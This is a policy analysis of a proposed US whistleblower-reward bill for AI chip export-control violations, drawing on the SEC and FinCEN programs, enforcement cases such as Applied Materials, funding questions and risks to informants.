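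The scandal broke in November, and Congress questioned Jensen Huang in the first week of December. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker who had to agree to attach the three bills to the NDAA, and he agreed shortly before opening the hearing with Huang (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

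The bills already had broad support in July, so the scandal was not the only cause, but it probably made further resistance embarrassing. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and accused Huang of now claiming to support it. The same week, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

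Huang's statement that he could not answer for his customers' sales also helps the case for whistleblower rewards, because employees further down the supply chain may be able to say where Nvidia's chips went if the company cannot or will not. McGuire concludes that the hearings showed the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies, but none of the reports on the hearings mentions the whistleblower bill.

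A reward program should meet less resistance than the bills now heading for passage. A sales ban takes revenue from law-abiding companies. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, and ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue. Tracking rules add work for every exporter, and the MATCH Act puts pressure on allied governments. The whistleblower bill would keep all currently legal sales legal, take its money from violators, and leave licensing decisions with the administration. It would also be awkward for a company to oppose, because the company would have to explain publicly why its employees should not report smuggling.

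The lack of opposition could also hurt the bill. Congressional leaders bargain over controversial bills because people are fighting for and against them, and an uncontroversial one can run out of time.

### What could happen before January

The NDAA is probably the bill's best remaining chance. Senate Democrats voted in July against starting debate on their chamber's version because of the Iran war and the cost of the package. The full Senate had not passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's NDAA with a Senate committee's draft. House and Senate leaders have since been working out a final text, which they had not released as of December 4.

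News reports on that text name only the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. McGuire also expects three export-control measures to pass by the end of the year. The whistleblower bill is therefore unlikely to be one of the main items in the deal, but it could still be in it, because the NDAA usually contains hundreds of provisions and reporters tend to cover the contested ones.

The House could also pass S. 1473 on its own. House leaders often bring up uncontroversial bills under a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, which S. 1473 could probably get. If the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, the bill would go to the president. If it substituted Kean's version, the Senate would have to approve the changes, and a single objection there could use up the little time left.

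If neither route works, both bills lapse when the Congress ends on January 3. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, but the Senate's passage and the 43–1 committee vote would no longer count.

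## Would rewards help BIS catch more violations?

Erich Grunewald and IAPS have made the fullest case for rewards. They argue that insiders in the chip supply chain see what BIS cannot, but have little reason to report it. Exposing an employer can end a career, so the argument depends on awards being both large and likely. If an engineer who earns $200,000 a year never worked in the industry again, she could lose $4 million over twenty years. A $20 million award would make up for that if she had better than a one-in-five chance of collecting it, but a $1 million award would not, even if she were certain to get it.

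Grunewald also expects rewards to deter violations. A smuggler needs bookkeepers, warehouse workers and freight agents to keep quiet, and a reward gives each of them a reason to talk. He adds that fines would pay for the program.

### The SEC's experience

The bill is modeled on a whistleblower program that Congress created in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. In one of the program's largest cases, insiders reported that the brokerage Merrill Lynch was using customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and two years later the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a combined $83 million, or 20 percent of that amount.

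The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but two people sent some 12,000 of them. It granted awards in 31 enforcement actions that year. Payments have varied widely, as figures from Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, show:

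| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The awards are very unequal, which the average doesn't show. By August 2026, three people had received nearly 90 percent of that year's money, and 14 had received less than $500,000 each. For comparison, the SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in all its cases that year, including $343 million in civil penalties.

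Estimates of the penalties that whistleblowers have helped the SEC obtain range from $6 billion to $22 billion. IAPS gives the lowest figure, "over $6bn" in the past decade, which is close to a sanctions total that the SEC published in 2022. Grunewald works backward from the $2.2 billion that the SEC had awarded by 2025. The total would be about $7 billion if every award had been 30 percent of the money collected, $11 billion at Merrill's 20 percent, and $22 billion at 10 percent.

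None of these figures measures what the program added. The SEC also pays people who assist investigations it has already opened, and it would have won some of those cases without their help.

Academic studies come closer to measuring the effect of rewards. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared two groups of companies before and after the SEC program began. State laws already rewarded people for exposing fraud at the first group, because state pension funds owned shares in those companies, while the SEC program introduced such rewards at the second. Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 percent less likely at the second group, relative to the first. Researchers cannot observe undetected fraud, so the estimate relies on indirect measures.

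*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies were detected. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where they could often earn a share of what the government recovered, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

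Both studies suggest that rewards work, but they cover large American companies with audited accounts. They provide little evidence about whether rewards would work for a reseller in Malaysia with a dozen employees.

### The Treasury's program

The Treasury's FinCEN program, which rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, is closer in subject. Congress created it in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 and added dedicated funding and a mandatory award range in 2022, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026).

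FinCEN had apparently paid no whistleblowers by the spring of 2026, when it proposed the rules it needed to process claims. Those rules would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) reports that the rules would allow FinCEN to start paying awards from a $300 million fund, and that FinCEN opened a dedicated tip portal only in February 2026.

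FinCEN received at least 270 separate tips between 2021 and May 2024, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Proposed Whistleblower Program*, or about 80 a year. The SEC gets far more. People may not have known about FinCEN's program, or may have doubted that it would pay. Either way, putting a reward into law did little by itself. The Senate's bill would give Commerce 120 days to do what FinCEN had not finished after five years.

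### Can BIS make violators pay?

The most serious objection to the bill is that some whistleblowers could take a large risk and earn nothing. Many smugglers are small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect a fine from them, and they may not have the money anyway. Grunewald calls this the most notable drawback and the hardest to predict.

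This happened at the SEC in September 2025, when the agency granted a whistleblower an award but paid nothing because it had collected no money in the case. The whistleblower had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and saved SEC staff a lot of time.

Grunewald and IAPS reply that many other violators can pay. Most large server builders and distributors are headquartered in the United States, and many foreign companies have assets there or rely on American suppliers and banks. In February 2026, for example, BIS (2026) announced that the chip equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China, BIS's second-highest penalty ever. The fine was the legal maximum for 56 shipments, worth about $126 million, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million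 Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Under the bill, a whistleblower whose information led to that fine could have received between $25 million and $76 million.

The reply is convincing for violations by large companies but weaker for chip smuggling, where the large company may have made a legal sale and the small one may have broken the law. An employee of the small company would then earn an award only if the evidence led back to a supplier that knew what was happening. A warehouse worker in Malaysia might have photographs of servers leaving for China but no idea what the server builder in California knew.

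Some of these employees might report anyway, as the anonymous tipster in Singapore did in the $390 million server case. BIS could also use their information to blacklist a reseller or stop its next shipment, but the employees would not be paid for it.

### What the awards might have been

TSMC's production of chips for Huawei fits the supporters' argument best. TSMC has factories in Arizona and depends on American equipment, so it could hardly refuse to pay a fine. If BIS collected the $1 billion that Reuters mentioned, the whistleblower would get between $100 million and $300 million; IAPS uses the upper figure. Grunewald estimates that an insider who came forward when TSMC had made half the chips would have received more than $150 million, which also assumes an award of about 30 percent. At 10 percent, the award would have been about $50 million.

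Several kinds of insider could have reported the violation. An employee of one of Huawei's front companies could have shown who the real customer was, but probably not what TSMC knew. A TSMC engineer who recognized the design, or a salesperson who had doubts about the customer, could have helped prove that TSMC ignored warning signs. The engineer's evidence would probably have supported a larger fine.

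Grunewald's example also shows that the bill may reward insiders for waiting while more chips reach China, because fines grow with the value of the illegal sales. Waiting is risky, though, because someone else may report first and the Senate's bill requires Commerce to consider timeliness when it sets an award. The SEC also considers timeliness, and it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025.

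An award is much less certain in the Megaspeed case. Megaspeed's finance staff could have described who really owned and funded the company after November 2023, and Nvidia's sales staff could have explained why a company with no customers became a certified partner. After Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, employees of other suppliers, possibly including Aivres, would have seen Megaspeed's new orders. To earn an award, any of these people would have had to tell Commerce something its investigation had not already found.

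BIS would also need to prove a violation, and Megaspeed denies committing one. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the theoretical maximum fine is very large, but nobody has established how many of those sales were illegal, if any. Megaspeed might also be unable to pay a large fine, especially if it owes lenders for the chips. BIS could more easily collect from a US supplier. If BIS could show that a supplier had sold Megaspeed $100 million worth of chips knowing that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, the whistleblower's award could reach $60 million.

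The Justice Department's lead role could shrink an award further. Criminal fines under the export control act are capped at $1 million per violation, and the bill provides no payment for seized chips. An insider who helps prosecutors win a major case could therefore receive a small fraction of what BIS might have paid after a civil fine.

### Would the fines cover the cost?

Grunewald acknowledges that the program may face a "bootstrapping problem", because it needs fines to pay for the work that produces fines. He thinks BIS's existing penalties would solve this within a year or two. The median annual total of those penalties since 1996 is $13 million, adjusted for inflation. IAPS gives a median of $29 million since fiscal 2011, with a range from $2.4 million to over $1 billion.

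Under the version of the bill that passed the Senate, the Accountability Fund would receive fines only from whistleblower cases, so most of that money would not reach the program. The $252 million from Applied Materials would have added nothing to the fund unless the case had depended on a whistleblower. Both medians also include criminal fines, which would probably go to crime victims.

If BIS collected $29 million in civil fines in a year, a fifth of it from whistleblower cases, the fund would receive $5.8 million and have about $4.6 million left after paying awards of 20 percent. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for Congress. Its *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026) puts the cost of a separate bill, which would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts, at $45 million through 2031, or about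 $360,000 per expert per year. At that rate, $4.6 million would pay for about a dozen experts for a year. CBO does not appear to have published an estimate for the whistleblower bill itself.

One large case would greatly change these numbers. If a whistleblower had prompted the Applied Materials fine, the fund would have kept at least $176 million after the award. But BIS could not save the surplus for years when fines bring in less, because the Treasury would take whatever exceeded the estimated cost of outstanding awards.

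The SEC's fund is more stable because it can take in money from cases that had no whistleblower and it keeps a reserve. In fiscal 2025, it paid whistleblowers $170 million, received almost no new sanctions money, and still ended the year with $319 million. BIS might have to subsidize its program from its regular budget until a big case came along.

The program could still pay for itself. If a tip leads to a fine that BIS would otherwise have missed, the government keeps at least 70 percent of the fine. The award is a loss if BIS would have brought the case anyway. Supporters are probably right that a few large new cases would outweigh such losses, but nobody has estimated how many such cases there would be.

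IAPS worries that BIS might pursue unjust fines to increase its own budget, so it wants to limit the fund to awards and the program's core work. The Senate's version allows some general enforcement spending, though the annual transfer to the Treasury reduces BIS's incentive to pursue such fines.

### Too many tips, too few investigators

More reports could strain BIS, which already struggles to follow up on what it knows and would have to judge every whistleblower's report within 60 days under the bill. IAPS replies that insiders would provide better leads, with documents and context that save investigators time, and that BIS's budget is growing. The SEC's unpaid whistleblower is a good example of how an insider can help.

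But the agency has to find that person among the others. The SEC barred five people from its program in fiscal 2025 for filing frivolous claims for awards, yet the two people who sent 12,000 tips had sent over 14,000 the year before. The Senate's bill would let Commerce bar people who repeatedly send reports it finds not credible. That should work better against this kind of flooding, except when people report anonymously. FinCEN's 80 tips a year suggest that BIS might not get a flood of tips, at least until it pays a large award.

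Companies may also fear false accusations. Under the Senate's version, a whistleblower who wants an award must submit the information under penalty of perjury, and an invented violation should not lead to a fine. But an innocent company could still spend months answering questions.

### Reporting to the company first

If rewards lead employees to go straight to the government, their companies may not learn about illegal shipments in time to stop them. But IAPS notes that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to report internally. The SEC encourages internal reporting by paying more to whistleblowers who do it and by letting them collect an award if their company then reports itself.

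The Senate's version leaves out both incentives. Its factors for setting an award do not include internal reporting, and an employee could lose the award if her company reported the violation to BIS before she did. The SEC's experience is therefore only partly reassuring, because employees would have a stronger reason to bypass their employer under this bill than under the SEC's program.

### Staged violations

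Rewards might also tempt someone to create a violation in order to report it. Grunewald points out that a group staging its own violation would lose money, because it would pay a $10 million fine to collect an award of $1 million to $3 million. An employee could profit only by causing an employer to break the law and pay the fine. Grunewald knows of no such case in other successful programs.

The SEC can reduce awards to people who took part in the wrongdoing, and it did so four times in fiscal 2025. The Senate's bill does not expressly tell Commerce to consider a whistleblower's guilt, but awards are optional, so Commerce could refuse to pay.

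### Waiting for the money

Grunewald warns that few insiders will risk their careers if they must wait a decade for an award. The Senate bill speeds up the first review but sets no deadline for paying awards. Employees would also have to trust Commerce to use its discretion generously.

The SEC's record might worry potential whistleblowers. In fiscal 2025 it gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. Many of the denied claims may have been hopeless, so a genuine insider probably has better odds than these numbers suggest. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" are self-defeating because senior executives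 will report only for large sums.

### Danger to informants abroad

People outside the United States report to American agencies. The SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries, and China was among the top five foreign sources in fiscal 2025. But an employee in China who exposes chip smuggling probably runs a greater risk than one who exposes securities fraud, because the Chinese government wants the chips.

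Anonymous reporting would help protect informants, but collecting an award could expose them. A warehouse worker who suddenly receives $20 million would find it hard to hide the money. The U.S. Senate text offers foreign informants no relocation or physical protection, and it lets Commerce share their information with foreign police. Some of the best-placed witnesses may not come forward, however large the award.

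### Letting whistleblowers sue

Grunewald suggests that Congress could also allow qui tam suits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the recovery. The False Claims Act of 1863 allows these suits against people who defraud the government through false claims for money. According to Grunewald, they produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under the act in 2022. Congress would need to pass a new law to allow them for export violations.

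Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower files a lawsuit in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. That option would be useful when BIS has too few investigators, since private lawyers could do much of the work.

It would also give private people influence over cases that involve intelligence and relations with foreign governments. The government can limit that influence by asking a court to end a suit. In November 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over a COVID-19 vaccine trial despite the whistleblower's objections. Willett (2026) wrote for the court in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

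Courts have not settled whether qui tam suits are constitutional. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the False Claims Act violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause by letting people the government never appointed exercise its power. The Eleventh Circuit overturned that ruling on September 1, 2026, holding that people who bring these suits are not government officers. It sent back to the trial court the arguments that the suits take away executive power that belongs to the president and interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026). Other challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits at the time, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

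Awards paid by an agency avoid this dispute because the government decides which cases to bring. Qui tam suits would not solve the problem of small foreign resellers either, because a whistleblower who won in court would still have to find assets to collect.
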